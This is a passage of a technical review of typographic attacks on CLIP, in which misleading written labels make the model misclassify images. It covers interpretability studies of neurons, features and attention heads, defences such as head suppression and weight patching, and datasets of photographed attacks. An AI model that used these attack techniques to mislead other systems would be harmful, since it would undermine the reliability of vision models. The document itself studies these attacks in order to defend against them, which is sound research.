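The idea that each concept has its own neuron has less support. Gandelsman and colleagues found neurons that combine unrelated concepts, such as one that responds to both cars and yachts. They also note that many neurons encode the same concept, so switching one off reveals little because others compensate. They measured this compensation for a whole layer at once. When they replaced the outputs of all the neurons in layer 9 with averages and let the later layers adjust, the model still classified 52.3% of ImageNet images correctly. When they removed only the contributions through later attention heads, which prevents the compensation, accuracy fell to 29.6%.

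This redundancy would make the missing test on neuron 1330 hard to interpret. If the dollar signs still produced "piggy bank" with the neuron held at its normal level, the neuron might be irrelevant, or other finance-related neurons might have produced the same result without it. Researchers would have to suppress the whole group to tell which.

Gandelsman and colleagues also used neurons to predict errors, and they included a control, which the 2021 attacks lacked. They looked for concepts that share neurons with a wrong class, then had an image generator add those concepts to pictures of the correct class. CLIP classified an average of 22.7 out of 100 such dog pictures as deer, compared with 0.3 when the neurons were chosen at random. For four other pairs of classes, 5.3 to 8 pictures in 100 fooled the model. Neurons therefore predict some of CLIP's mistakes, but these attacks used 100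 neurons at a time and relied on depicted objects, so they provide little evidence about written words.

### Tests on sparse features

If concepts are spread over several neurons, and each neuron responds to several concepts, single neurons may be the wrong unit to test. An alternative is to use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large dictionary. Researchers can set a feature to zero and see how the model's answer changes.

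Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained such dictionaries on ViT-B-32, expanding 768 dimensions into 49,152 features. Some features can control the answer alone. Turning up a "dragon" feature far enough moved nearly all the probability to "dragon". In samples of a quarter of the units in one layer, features gave control over about 550 concepts from a vocabulary of 5,000, while the model's own neurons gave control over about 50. Most of that difference arose because the samples contained some 12,000 features and only 192 neurons. A layer with 768 neurons can't have one for every word that might appear on a label.

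They then tried to stop typographic attacks. They compared the features' average activations on clean images and on the same images with misleading text, and selected the features that were much more active with text, along with others pointing in similar directions. This gave 495 features, about 1% of the total. Setting them to zero had the following effect on accuracy under attack, the share of attacked images for which the model still names the object:

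| Set of photographed attacks | No change to the model | 495 features set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 66% | 72% |
| PAINT | 63% | 67% |
| Materzyńska and colleagues | 54% | 79% |

Blocking the words lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by 0.7 percentage points. Such a small drop is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the neuron account, in which "pizza" on a label works only through the units that recognise pizzas. If that were true, blocking the word should also make the model worse at recognising pizzas. Much of the words' influence instead depended on features that the model barely needs for recognising objects.

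However, the selection method makes this result more likely. A feature for pizza would respond to the word "pizza", but if each picture carries a different attack word, that word appears on only a few of them. The feature's average activation would hardly rise, so Joseph and colleagues would not have selected it. Their method finds features that respond to writing in general and tends to miss multimodal ones. The missed features could account for some of the remaining errors, especially on RTA-100 and PAINT, where the gains were small.

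Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, address the difference between what a feature responds to and how much it affects the answer. They estimate the effect of feature $j$ on the similarity $y$ between an image and a text as

$$R_j=y-y\big|_{a_j=0}\approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

which is the drop in similarity that would follow from setting the feature's activation $a_j$ to zero. They checked the estimate by deleting features in order of $R_j$, and the similarity fell faster than when they ranked features by activation strength or at random. A strong response is therefore not a reliable guide to a feature's influence, and the same caution applies to neuron 1330.

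Dreyer and colleagues then searched for features that contributed far more than usual to a confident wrong answer. They inspected these by hand and counted over 220 failure cases in four groups: writing in the image, ambiguous words such as "crane", compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", and misleading visual cues. So individual features contribute to some typographic errors in images that nobody designed as attacks.

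They also found that, on images with misleading text, zero-shot classification did worse than linear classifiers trained on the same embeddings, and that putting the class name into a template such as "an image of ..." helped. In Joseph and colleagues' results, a defence that only adds a learned token before each class name raised accuracy under attack on the Materzyńska set from 54% to 83%, without changing the image encoder. If a written word and a photograph produced the same activations, no choice of sentence could separate them. The embedding must therefore keep some information about whether a concept came from writing or from an object, and zero-shot classification with a bare class name makes poor use of it.

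In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for the two kinds of information separately by training a dictionary for each attention head in the last fifth of the network. They found "semantic" features that respond to similar-looking pictures, such as mallards, and "lexical" features that respond to very different pictures with similar writing. One lexical feature grouped "Tamron" with "Tabor", which resemble each other only in spelling. Suppressing the heads with mostly lexical features raised average accuracy under attack across five models from 45.6% to 82.4% on the Materzyńska set and lowered accuracy on clean images by one point. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) likewise found that attention heads add information about written words to the class token, whereas the MLP blocks, which contain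 the neurons, tend to make that information harder to extract.

These results suggest that vision transformers process a written word for part of the network's depth in components that specialise in writing, and that the word's influence depends on those components. They don't rule out multimodal units in later layers. Liu and colleagues average their scores over all the features in a head and leave intermediate heads unclassified, so they could easily miss a feature that responds to both spiders and the word "spider". Blocking the signal from the written word before it reached such a feature would stop the attack just as well. So neuron 244 in the ResNet may combine signals from the word and the picture after earlier layers, which Goh and colleagues did not study in detail, have read the word.

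## Can reading be separated from seeing inside the model?

If CLIP used the same components for written words and for objects throughout the network, removing its ability to read would also damage its ability to recognise objects. Several researchers have tried to remove the reading ability, first from the finished embedding and later from the layers that produce it. They removed much of it, and ordinary recognition accuracy fell by between zero and about six percentage points.

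### Matching pictures of words

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, first tested whether a photograph of a thing and a picture of its written name get similar embeddings. They rendered the name of every class in a dataset on a white background, then embedded these pictures and a set of photographs with the image encoder of a ViT-B/32, without using the text encoder. They assigned each photograph to the class whose written name had the closest embedding.

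| Method | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph matched to a picture of the class name | 15.58% | 10.58% |
| Ordinary zero-shot classification, without tuned templates | 37.25% | 56.72% |
| Chance | 0.27% | 0.10% |

Places365 contains photographs of 365 kinds of places, such as playgrounds. The letters of "playground" look nothing like swings and slides, so any similarity between the encoder's representations of the word and the scene most likely comes from their meaning. That similarity is limited, though. Matching a photograph to the text encoder's representation of the name works more than twice as well on Places365, and five times as well on ImageNet, as matching it to an image of the written name.

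Some photographs may also match a written word by their letters alone, because the word appears in them. Materzyńska and colleagues point out that signs and product labels often appear beside the things they name. A photograph of a bakery, for example, could have "bakery" over the door. This probably explains little of the ImageNet result, since hundreds of ImageNet's classes are animals, which rarely appear beside their names.

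For the second test, Materzyńska and colleagues removed meaning by generating 20,000 random strings of three to eight letters. They rendered each string as a picture and had CLIP match the pictures with the strings, this time using both encoders. CLIP picked the right string for a picture in 61.77% of cases and the right picture for a string in 79.19%, compared with 0.005% by chance.

A string such as "jqtibdy" has no meaning and was probably not in CLIP's training data, so the encoders can only match it by its letters. A model that recognised familiar words only as whole shapes would have failed this test. Scores were higher for real words, at 76.38% and 91.46%, so meaning or familiarity helps, but CLIP can evidently match spellings without either. These results don't show whether spelling and meaning occupy different parts of the embedding.

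### Two projections of the embedding

A ViT-B/32 embedding has 512 numbers, one for each of 512 perpendicular directions. Materzyńska and colleagues looked for a smaller set of directions that would preserve either the spelling or the visual content and drop the other. They leave CLIP itself unchanged and multiply every embedding $v$ by a matrix $W$ whose rows are those directions. They then compare images and texts by cosine similarity as before, using the shorter vectors $Wv$.

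Each training example had five parts: a photograph $x_i$, its class name $y_i$, a picture $x_t$ of some unrelated word, the same word $y_t$ as text, and a copy $x_{it}$ of the photograph with that word written on it. Half of the words were nonsense strings. Let $L(a,b)$ be CLIP's usual contrastive loss for matching $a$ with $b$ after the projection. The six pairs that the researchers used fall into two groups:

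$$L_{\text{see}}=L(x_i,y_i)+L(x_{it},y_i)+L(x_{it},x_i)$$

$$L_{\text{read}}=L(x_t,y_t)+L(x_{it},x_t)+L(x_{it},y_t)$$

The "forget to spell" projection minimises the first group and maximises the second, and "learn to spell" does the opposite:

$$L_{\text{forget}}=L_{\text{see}}-L_{\text{read}}+\gamma\lVert I-WW^{\top}\rVert$$

$$L_{\text{spell}}=L_{\text{read}}-L_{\text{see}}+\gamma\lVert I-WW^{\top}\rVert$$

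The best versions kept all three terms that they minimised but only one of those that they maximised.

The last term is zero when the rows of $W$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. It stops $W$ from stretching and mixing the embedding into something new, so the projection can do little more than select information already in CLIP's embedding. Without this term, the "forget" version classified only 12.89% of clean photographs correctly.

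Spelling worked best with 64 directions, and "forget to spell" worked best with 256. On validation images, the results were:

| Task | Full embedding | "Learn to spell" | "Forget to spell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a clean ImageNet photograph | 56.72% | 0.19% | 50.37% |
| Classify it with a word written on it | 33.04% | 0.13% | 40.62% |
| Match a picture of a real word to the word | 76.27% | 91.89% | 1.39% |
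| Match a picture of a nonsense string to the string | 61.88% | 88.15% | 0.09% |
| Identify the real word written on a photograph | 62.57% | 90.30% | 0.18% |

CLIP matches pictures of words with the right strings more accurately using 64 directions in its embedding, an eighth of the dimensions, than using the whole embedding, presumably because the other dimensions add differences that have nothing to do with letters. The same 64 directions are almost useless for recognising objects. This result didn't depend on penalising object recognition during training, since a version trained only to match pictures of words with strings still classified just 0.99% of clean photographs correctly. The spelling directions also worked on cropped photographs of real signs and labels, where their accuracy was less than five points below that of the full embedding.

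"Forget to spell", the projection meant to remove spelling, raised accuracy by 7.6 points on photographs with a word and lowered it by 6.4 on clean ones. Some of that loss may be unrelated to reading, since the projection also discards half of the dimensions, and Materzyńska and colleagues do not report how much a projection using an arbitrary set of 256 directions would lower accuracy. An added word still lowered accuracy by almost ten points after the projection, compared with 24 points before it. Some of the remaining drop could be because the letters cover part of the picture, and some of the word's meaning may also have survived the projection.

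Materzyńska and colleagues also used the projections to steer an image generator, which adjusted a picture to bring its embedding as close as possible to a prompt's. With the full embedding, the prompt "peas" produced both peas and the letters of the word. The "learn to spell" projection produced imperfect but legible lettering, while the "forget to spell" projection showed the object without the word. But for nonsense prompts, "forget to spell" still produced textures that resembled writing, though less like the Latin alphabet. On photographs of objects with sticky notes, the same projection raised accuracy under attack from 49.4% to 77.2%, even though the researchers had trained it only on text added by software.

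### Attention heads and the class token

The embedding is the image encoder's final output, so a projection can remove information about writing from it but can't show how that information got there. In a vision transformer, only attention can carry that information from the image patches to the embedding.

The class token, the extra vector that becomes the embedding, starts out the same for every image, and attention heads copy information from the patches into it. For the class token, each head computes weights $a_0,\dots,a_L$ that add up to 1, where $a_0$ belongs to the class token itself and the rest belong to the $L$ patches. The head then contributes

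$$o=\sum_{t=0}^{L}a_t v_t$$

where $v_t$ is a short vector that the head computes from token $t$. A patch with a large weight has a large influence on the result. ViT-B has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, or 144 in total. The MLP blocks rework what the class token already contains but do not bring in anything from the patches, so everything specific to a picture has to come through the heads.

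Heads can have different roles. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) describes heads in the last four layers of a ViT-L by the phrases that best fit their output. Many of the phrases for one head concern the number of subjects, such as "Image with a trio of friends", while those for some other heads mostly name places. If writing also had its own heads, switching them off should make the model worse at reading and leave its other abilities mostly intact.

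### Switching off the heads that carry writing

Hufe and colleagues first looked for the depth at which information about written words reaches the class token. They wrote a wrong class name on each picture in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and trained linear probes on the class token after every layer. Probes for the object improved gradually with depth, while probes for the written word did poorly in the early layers and then improved abruptly in the second half of the network, reaching over 99% accuracy by the last layer in every model.

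To find the heads responsible, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs that originally contained little writing. Because they knew which patches held the text, they could score each head by the share of its attention to patches that went to those patches:

$$T=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{text}}a_t(x)}{\sum_{t=1}^{L}a_t(x)}$$

where the outer sum runs over the photographs $x$. In ViT-B, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all of them in the second half of the network. The written-word probes only began to improve sharply after the layers containing these heads.

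Their method, Dyslexify, goes through the heads from the highest score down. It sets each head's contribution to the class token to zero and keeps the change if accuracy under attack improves. The search stops before accuracy on clean images falls by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row bring no improvement. The method needs labelled images for these checks but does not retrain the model. For comparison, Hufe and colleagues also left the model unchanged and used a text detector to blur the writing in each image.

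| Model | Heads switched off | Clean accuracy, before and after | Under attack, original | Under attack, heads off | Under attack, text blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4%, 75.0% | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8%, 79.5% | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7%, 83.4% | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2%, 82.6% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
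| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1%, 84.7% | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

Blurring is the better defence in all five models, and it shows roughly how much accuracy can be recovered by making the text unreadable before the model processes it. Switching off the heads recovered about 92% of that amount in ViT-B but only two thirds in ViT-G. So eight heads account for nearly all of the damage that readable text does in ViT-B, while much of the damage in ViT-G must come through heads that Dyslexify left on. When the images were already blurred, switching off the heads changed accuracy by at most 1.1 points, as one would expect if these heads mainly carry information about writing.

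Hufe and colleagues also varied the strength of the intervention. They set a head's weight on the class token to a chosen value $\alpha$ and rescaled its weights on the patches to fit:

$$a'_0=\alpha,\qquad a'_t=(1-\alpha)\frac{a_t}{\sum_{s=1}^{L}a_s}\quad\text{for } t\geq 1$$

At $\alpha=1$, the head copies nothing from the patches. The written word's influence over the answer decreased as $\alpha$ rose and increased as $\alpha$ fell. This graded effect in both directions is better causal evidence than the on-off test alone, because a head that was merely active near text would not be expected to produce it.

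The highest-scoring head in ViT-B, in layer 6, appears to do something like this by itself. It puts more weight on the patches when a picture contains text and more on the class token when it doesn't. It also put high weight on the patches for some ordinary ImageNet pictures, in which the researchers found watermarks and copyright tags.

The same approach worked on a CLIP model that other researchers had adapted to diagnose skin lesions. Misleading text lowered its accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the selected heads raised it to 81.4%.

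Dyslexify barely lowers the clean accuracies in the table, but ImageNet pictures rarely require a model to read. On cropped photographs of words, with a short list of candidates, ViT-B's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% and ViT-bigG's from 74.8% to 54.5%. That is a large loss for any application that needs to read signs or packaging. ViT-bigG still identified about half of the words, so it must have other heads that carry writing. Accuracy on other object datasets mostly stayed within a point of the original, although ViT-L lost 1.7 points on aircraft types and 1.2 on food dishes.

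Dyslexify also leaves the writing in the patch vectors and blocks only its path to the class token. This protects the embedding, but many chat models take the patch vectors from a CLIP encoder and would still receive the text.

### Scoring heads without labels

A high attention weight doesn't show what a head copies. It could attend to a patch with letters on it and pass on the colour of the paper. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, therefore scored heads by both the weights and the content. They draw a random direction $u$ in a head's output space and measure how strongly the output points along it, $F(u)=o\cdot u$. They then calculate how $F$ would change if the head paid slightly more attention to patch $j$. With $s_j$ as the score from which the softmax produces the weight $a_j$, the answer is

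$$\frac{\partial F(u)}{\partial s_j}=a_j\left(v_j\cdot u-F(u)\right)$$

This is positive when patch $j$ contains more of the direction $u$ than the head's output does. Liu and colleagues keep the positive values and average them separately over the patches with text, giving $m_{\text{text}}$, and over the rest, giving $m_{\text{rest}}$. The score for the head is the average of

$$\frac{m_{\text{text}}}{m_{\text{text}}+m_{\text{rest}}}$$

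over many random directions and images. The images need no class labels, because the researchers add the text themselves and know where it is.

It may seem odd that random directions could reveal anything about writing. Most of them correspond to no recognisable concept, and Liu and colleagues compare the procedure to a lottery in which a few draws happen to line up with one. But the averages have a simpler interpretation. For directions drawn from a normal distribution with variance $1/d$, where $d$ is the size of the head's output, the expected positive part of the derivative is

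$$\frac{a_j\,\lVert v_j-o\rVert}{\sqrt{2\pi d}}$$

A patch therefore counts more when the head gives it a high weight and when its content differs from the head's overall output. Apart from the effect of taking the ratio before averaging, the method does not depend on favorable random draws. It extends Hufe and colleagues' attention score by also measuring how distinctive the copied content is.

Liu and colleagues searched the last fifth of each network and selected the heads that scored more than about one standard deviation above the average for their layer. They suppressed these by setting $\alpha$ to 1. On ImageNet pictures to which an image editor had added neon signs, billboards and other realistic text, the results were:

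| Model | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 54.6% to 74.2% | 33.0% to 7.1% | 74.8% to 74.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | 58.2% to 74.9% | 32.9% to 12.1% | 80.0% to 79.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | 56.6% to 79.1% | 36.9% to 9.5% | 83.8% to 82.9% |
| ViT-g/14 | 57.0% to 76.4% | 36.4% to 12.7% | 83.8% to 83.3% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 62.3% to 80.6% | 31.0% to 8.9% | 85.3% to 84.6% |

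In ViT-H/14, a stricter threshold selected only four heads, and suppressing them raised accuracy on the attacks in RTA-100 from 53.4% to 66.5% without lowering clean accuracy. Suppressing 15 heads raised accuracy under attack to 76.3% but lowered clean accuracy by half a percentage point. Suppressing 24 brought no further gain.

The same group's feature dictionaries, which sort heads into "lexical" and "semantic" ones, offer another way to choose. For each feature, Liu and colleagues take the $N$ images that activate it most and compute their average similarity, which they call the Clarity Score:

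$$CS=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $x_i$ is CLIP's embedding of the $i$-th image. Semantic features score high and lexical ones low, so a head with many low-scoring features is a candidate for suppression. Finding such heads requires no labels or added text.

The abstract claims an improvement of up to 46.9% for an accuracy loss of up to 1% on ordinary images. The 46.9 figure is in percentage points and comes from one model, ViT-H/14, whose accuracy on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs rose from 39.4% to about 86%. The 1% figure is the average loss over five models, but ViT-bigG/14 lost 3.3 points. The smallest gain was 6.4 points, for ViT-L/14 on the 110 photographs in PAINT, with a 95% confidence interval of −2.7 to 15.5.

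A more informative result is the comparison with random heads. For each model, Liu and colleagues drew 20 random sets of heads from the same late layers, each as large as the selected set, and suppressed those instead. The table gives changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on the pictures with realistic text and on clean ones:

| Model | Selected heads, attacked | Random heads, attacked (average) | Random heads, attacked (best of 20) | Selected heads, clean | Random heads, clean (average) |
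|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +18.6 | −5.1 | +11.8 | −0.4 | −11.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | +14.6 | −0.8 | +11.7 | −0.3 | −8.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | +23.3 | +7.9 | +16.5 | −0.5 | −4.3 |
| ViT-g/14 | +18.5 | +4.8 | +16.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | +12.8 | −3.7 | +12.6 | −3.3 | −8.9 |

On average, suppressing random sets of late heads did much more damage to clean accuracy than suppressing the selected heads, and it often made the attacks worse. This rules out the explanation that suppressing any late heads weakens the written word by weakening everything. But the best random sets came fairly close to the selected ones, and in ViT-bigG/14 the two were nearly equal. Enough of the late heads probably process writing that a random set can include several of them by chance.

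Liu and colleagues also tried suppressing a selected head only when its output was unusually strong for a given image. This cut the average loss of accuracy on clean images from 1.0 to 0.2 points, and from 3.3 to 0.4 in ViT-bigG/14, but accuracy on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs fell from 82.4% to 76.8%. The loss on clean images therefore seems to come mostly from images on which these heads behave normally, rather than from those in which useful writing makes them respond strongly. If so, the "lexical" heads also contribute slightly to recognising objects, and the heads are only partly specialised.

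The evidence is weaker for encoders inside chat models, which pass on all the patch vectors. On questions about images with misleading text, suppressing heads chosen with random directions improved accuracy by one to two points in Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 models and hardly at all in InternVL3.5. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 with heads chosen by the dictionary method, but suppressing random heads worked just as well on the easy and medium questions.

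### How this fits with multimodal neurons

The heads that these methods find seem to respond to the form of writing rather than its meaning. When Liu and colleagues replaced the added words with scrambled letter shapes, the dictionary-based ranking of heads by their response to text hardly changed in ViT-B/16 (rank correlation 0.98) and stayed similar in ViT-H/14 (0.79). Individual features within the heads can be much more specific. In a test with 100 different words on the images, 69% of the text features in one late layer of ViT-B/16 had a single word on at least half of the ten images that activated the feature most strongly. Such a head could pass on which word is present without representing its meaning.

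Meaning does enter somewhere, or photographs of playgrounds would not match the written word, and multimodal neurons in later layers could still supply it.

But the nonsense strings suggest that a label could mislead CLIP without any multimodal neuron. The text encoder represents the spelling of the candidate label, and the image encoder represents the spelling of the word on the note. An "iPod" note could therefore raise the score of "a photo of an iPod" because the spellings match, whether or not the model connects either with a music player. This would help explain why labels misled CLIP about the purse in Noever and Noever's experiment only when they matched a candidate exactly.

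Meaning must matter in OpenAI's linear probe, where "trash" produced "waste container", because the probe had no written candidates whose spelling could match the label. Both spelling and meaning can influence zero-shot classification, which fits Dreyer and colleagues' finding that misleading text harms it more than it harms linear classifiers. The neuron account may therefore be right about the probe's response to "trash" but leave out much of why the apple is misclassified.

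Repeating the probe attacks on embeddings from which "forget to spell" has removed the letters could separate the effect of a label's spelling from that of its meaning. If "trash" still produced "waste container" nearly as often, its meaning would have to lie outside the spelling directions. Materzyńska and colleagues tested their projections only with written class names, and the later work on heads likewise measured its gains with zero-shot classification.

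## What did the first collections of photographed labels contain and show?

Most early measurements came from synthetic attacks, because a program can add text to thousands of pictures in the time it takes a person to write one label. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, used a more varied method than OpenAI's on pictures from ten existing datasets. Their program cropped each picture to 224 by 224 pixels and put one wrong class name at a random place. It chose among three fonts, eight colours and sizes between 20 and 40 points, and gave the letters a thin outline in another colour.

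The average accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 over the ten datasets fell from 61.6% to 34.6%. Its accuracy fell from 87.4% to 59.0% on photographs of pets, and from 43.0% to 4.9% on satellite pictures. The satellite dataset has ten classes, so random guessing would score about 10%. The model scored lower because the written word consistently led it to choose a wrong class.

A note on a real mug looks different from the crisp, outlined letters placed on top of these pictures. It bends with the surface, catches shadows and may tilt away from the camera, and its letters shrink as the camera moves back. Synthetic letters could therefore be better or worse at fooling a model than a real note, and defences trained on them might learn to ignore only lettering of that kind. To find out, researchers had to photograph real objects with written labels stuck on them, and three teams did so in 2022 and 2023.

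### How the teams made their photographs

Materzyńska and colleagues systematically combined 20 objects with 8 attack words in a set of 180 photographs (a caption in the same paper gives 200). Twenty objects and eight words make only 160 combinations, so the other 20 photographs most likely show each object once without an attack word. Azuma and Matsui count 19 objects and 171 photographs in the set, which is also nine per object. Liu and colleagues give the same count as Azuma and Matsui, but their scores for unmodified models on this set are all multiples of 1/160, as if they had used only the photographs with an attack word.

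Photographs without an attack word would inflate the published accuracies. ViT-B/32's 49.4% before the "forget to spell" projection and 77.2% after it correspond to 89 and 139 correct answers on the 180 photographs. If 20 of the photographs had no attack word and the model got all of those right, its accuracy under attack was 43% before the projection and 74% after it, which is still a large improvement.

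Materzyńska and colleagues also compared the photographs with the objects' names and the attack words. Before the projection, a photograph was strongly similar to the word on its note, whatever the object was. The projection weakened that similarity but kept the similarity to the object's name.

Every object appears with the same eight words, so a researcher can use this set to check whether some words mislead the model on nearly every object, or whether the model easily misclassifies some objects whichever word is on them. But eight words are too few to learn much about words in general. The 160 photographs also show only 20 objects, so they provide less information than 160 unrelated pictures would.

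In *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) built nearly the opposite kind of set, placing notes on objects and taking 110 photographs. These cover 89 kinds of object by Azuma and Matsui's count, so most objects appear only once or twice. The set covers more kinds of household object, but if the model fails on a photograph, there is usually no second picture of the same object to show whether the word or the object caused the failure.

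The team needed the photographs to test a defence called PAINT, and later papers use that name for the photographs too. PAINT starts from a model with weights $\theta_{\text{zs}}$. The researchers fine-tune a copy on pictures with misleading text added by software, which gives weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$, and then mix the two:

$$\theta_{\text{patch}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{zs}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{ft}}$$

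Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the original model, and $\alpha=1$ gives the fine-tuned one. The aim is to find a value in between that keeps most of the resistance to text without losing accuracy on other tasks.

Ilharco and colleagues gave each model only two candidate labels per photograph, the object and the word on the note. Larger models were more susceptible, and patching raised the accuracy of ViT-L/14 by 41 percentage points. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the unmodified ViT-L/14 must have scored 59% or less, where random guessing would average 50%.

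Azuma and Matsui thought the two sets together were too small to represent a variety of attacks, so they made a third, RTA-100. It has 1,000 photographs of objects in 100 categories, and each object has a tag with the name of another object in the collection. For example, a frisbee is tagged "pen".

They chose each tag's appearance at random before taking the pictures, which keeps a colour from ending up mostly on one kind of object. The lettering was normal, bold or italic, the tag was yellow, green, blue or pink, and the pen was black, red, purple or brown. They took every picture with an iPhone X, standing between 10 centimetres and 2 metres from the object and keeping the whole word in view.

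This design should let researchers test Noever and Noever's observation that black letters sometimes worked where red ones didn't. Each pen colour should have about 250 photographs, enough to detect a difference of about nine percentage points between two colours. However, Azuma and Matsui report only the overall accuracy.

The distance could matter even more than the colour. The photographs are 3,024 pixels wide, but they are shrunk to 224 pixels for ViT-B/32. A tag that takes up a tenth of the picture's width would then be about 22 pixels wide, less than one of the model's 32-pixel patches, and each letter of "pen" would be at most about seven pixels wide. In some of the photographs that CLIP classified correctly, the word may therefore have been too small for the model to recognise, even though a person could easily read it in the original.

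Azuma and Matsui describe all the pictures in their RTA-100 dataset as photographs of tagged objects. Liu and colleagues instead describe the dataset as a mixture of synthetic and photographed attacks, perhaps because Azuma and Matsui also used synthetic attacks on ten ordinary datasets in the same paper.

### The first scores

Azuma and Matsui tested the unmodified ViT-B/32 on all three sets. For each set, the candidate labels were the names of all its objects and all the words on its notes. The counts of correct answers below were calculated from their percentages, and the 95% margins of error were calculated as if each photograph were independent.

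| Set | Photographs | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materzyńska and colleagues | 171 | 43.3% | 74 | ±7 points |
| PAINT | 110 | 50.0% | 55 | ±9 points |
| RTA-100 | 1,000 | 47.2% | 472 | ±3 points |

CLIP failed to name the object in about half of the photographs in each set. The margins of error overlap so much that the order of the three sets means little. The first set's true margin is wider than the table shows because some of its objects are repeated.

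The notes may not have caused all of these failures, since CLIP also makes mistakes on ordinary pictures. Azuma and Matsui had the original pictures for their synthetic attacks, so they could calculate that the added text lowered accuracy by 27 points on average. For the photographs, they report only how often CLIP was right with the note present, and give no scores for the same objects without it.

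The first row also shows how much the details of a test can affect the result. Materzyńska and colleagues reported 89 correct answers from the same encoder on 180 photographs. Azuma and Matsui's version of the set seems to lack one object and its nine photographs. If the encoder had been right about all nine, 80 correct answers would have remained, but Azuma and Matsui found 74. So the encoder was wrong about at least six photographs it had previously got right, although neither the encoder nor the photographs had changed. The two teams used different prompt templates, "an image of a ..." and "a photo of a ...", and may have used different lists of candidates.

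### Two candidates or a hundred

The length of that list makes a large difference. The following cosines are invented, for a photograph of a mug with a note that says "pen", and the scale is 100 as before:

| Candidate | Cosine | Probability with two candidates | Probability with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| mug | 0.27 | 73% | 24% |
| pen | 0.26 | 27% | 9% |
| cup | 0.28 | not on the list | 67% |

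With two candidates, the model names the object and the attack fails. If "cup" is added to the list, the answer counts as wrong, even though the model ranked "pen" last. A list of 100 household objects will contain many such near-synonyms and lookalikes, and each can cause a mistake unrelated to the note.

Let $s_o$ be the similarity between the photograph and the object's name, $s_w$ the similarity with the attack word, and $s_1,\dots,s_{98}$ the similarities with the other names on a list of 100. The model is right in the two-way test if

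$$s_o>s_w$$

and right in the test with 100 candidates only if

$$s_o>s_w\quad\text{and}\quad s_o>\max_j s_j$$

The second condition includes the first, so a model can never score higher with the long list than with the short one on the same photographs. If a model ranks the object's name above the attack word in 700 of 1,000 photographs, but ranks a third name above both in 200 of those, it scores 70% with the short list and 50% with the long one.

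Random guessing would score 50% with two candidates and 1% with 100. A score of 47% is therefore worse than guessing in a two-way test but far better than guessing on RTA-100, where it means the model often recognised the object despite the tag.

The errors also differ in meaning. In a two-way test, every wrong answer is the attack word, so the attack success rate is 100% minus the accuracy. On RTA-100, ViT-B/32 missed the object in 528 photographs (52.8%), but some of its answers may have been neither the object nor the attack word, so this figure does not show how often the tag determined the answer.

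This is probably part of why patching looks so much better in one paper than in another. Ilharco and colleagues report a gain of 41 points for ViT-L/14 with two candidates. When Azuma and Matsui patched a ViT-B/32, with $\alpha=0.35$, and scored it on the same 110 photographs with the long list, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.2%, a gain of nine photographs. The models and the fine-tuning also differed, so the list can't account for the whole gap. A longer list also doesn't always go with a lower score. Materzyńska and colleagues' set has the shortest list under Azuma and Matsui's rule, at most 28 names, and ViT-B/32 got its lowest score there.

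### Did photographs lead to different conclusions?

They did for the choice between defences. Azuma and Matsui compared the patched encoder with the "forget to spell" projection, again using ViT-B/32:

| Pictures | Unmodified | Patched encoder | "Forget to spell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary datasets | 61.6% | 59.6% | 49.5% |
| The same pictures with synthetic attacks | 34.6% | 49.9% | 37.4% |
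| Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs | 43.3% | 53.2% | 77.8% |
| PAINT photographs | 50.0% | 58.2% | 55.5% |
| RTA-100 | 47.2% | 53.6% | 57.6% |

Patching beats the projection by 12 points on synthetic attacks, but the projection is ahead by an average of almost 9 points on the photographs. A researcher who had only the synthetic pictures would have picked patching, which does worse on the photographs.

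Part of this reversal comes from the projection's 12-point loss on ordinary pictures from the ten datasets, which include aircraft types and car models. That loss puts it at a disadvantage from the start of the synthetic test. Its lead on the photographs comes mostly from the set its own makers built. The patched encoder does better on the PAINT photographs, though only by three pictures. RTA-100 is the fairest of the three sets for this comparison because neither team made it, and the projection leads by four points on it.

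Still, fine-tuning may have made the patched encoder too dependent on the look of the synthetic text. It adjusts the weights of the whole image encoder, which can easily learn the quirks of three fonts. The projection is much less able to do this because it only selects directions from CLIP's embedding. Azuma and Matsui suggest something similar about their own defence, a learned token in front of each class name, which also did worse than the patched encoder on synthetic attacks and better on photographs.

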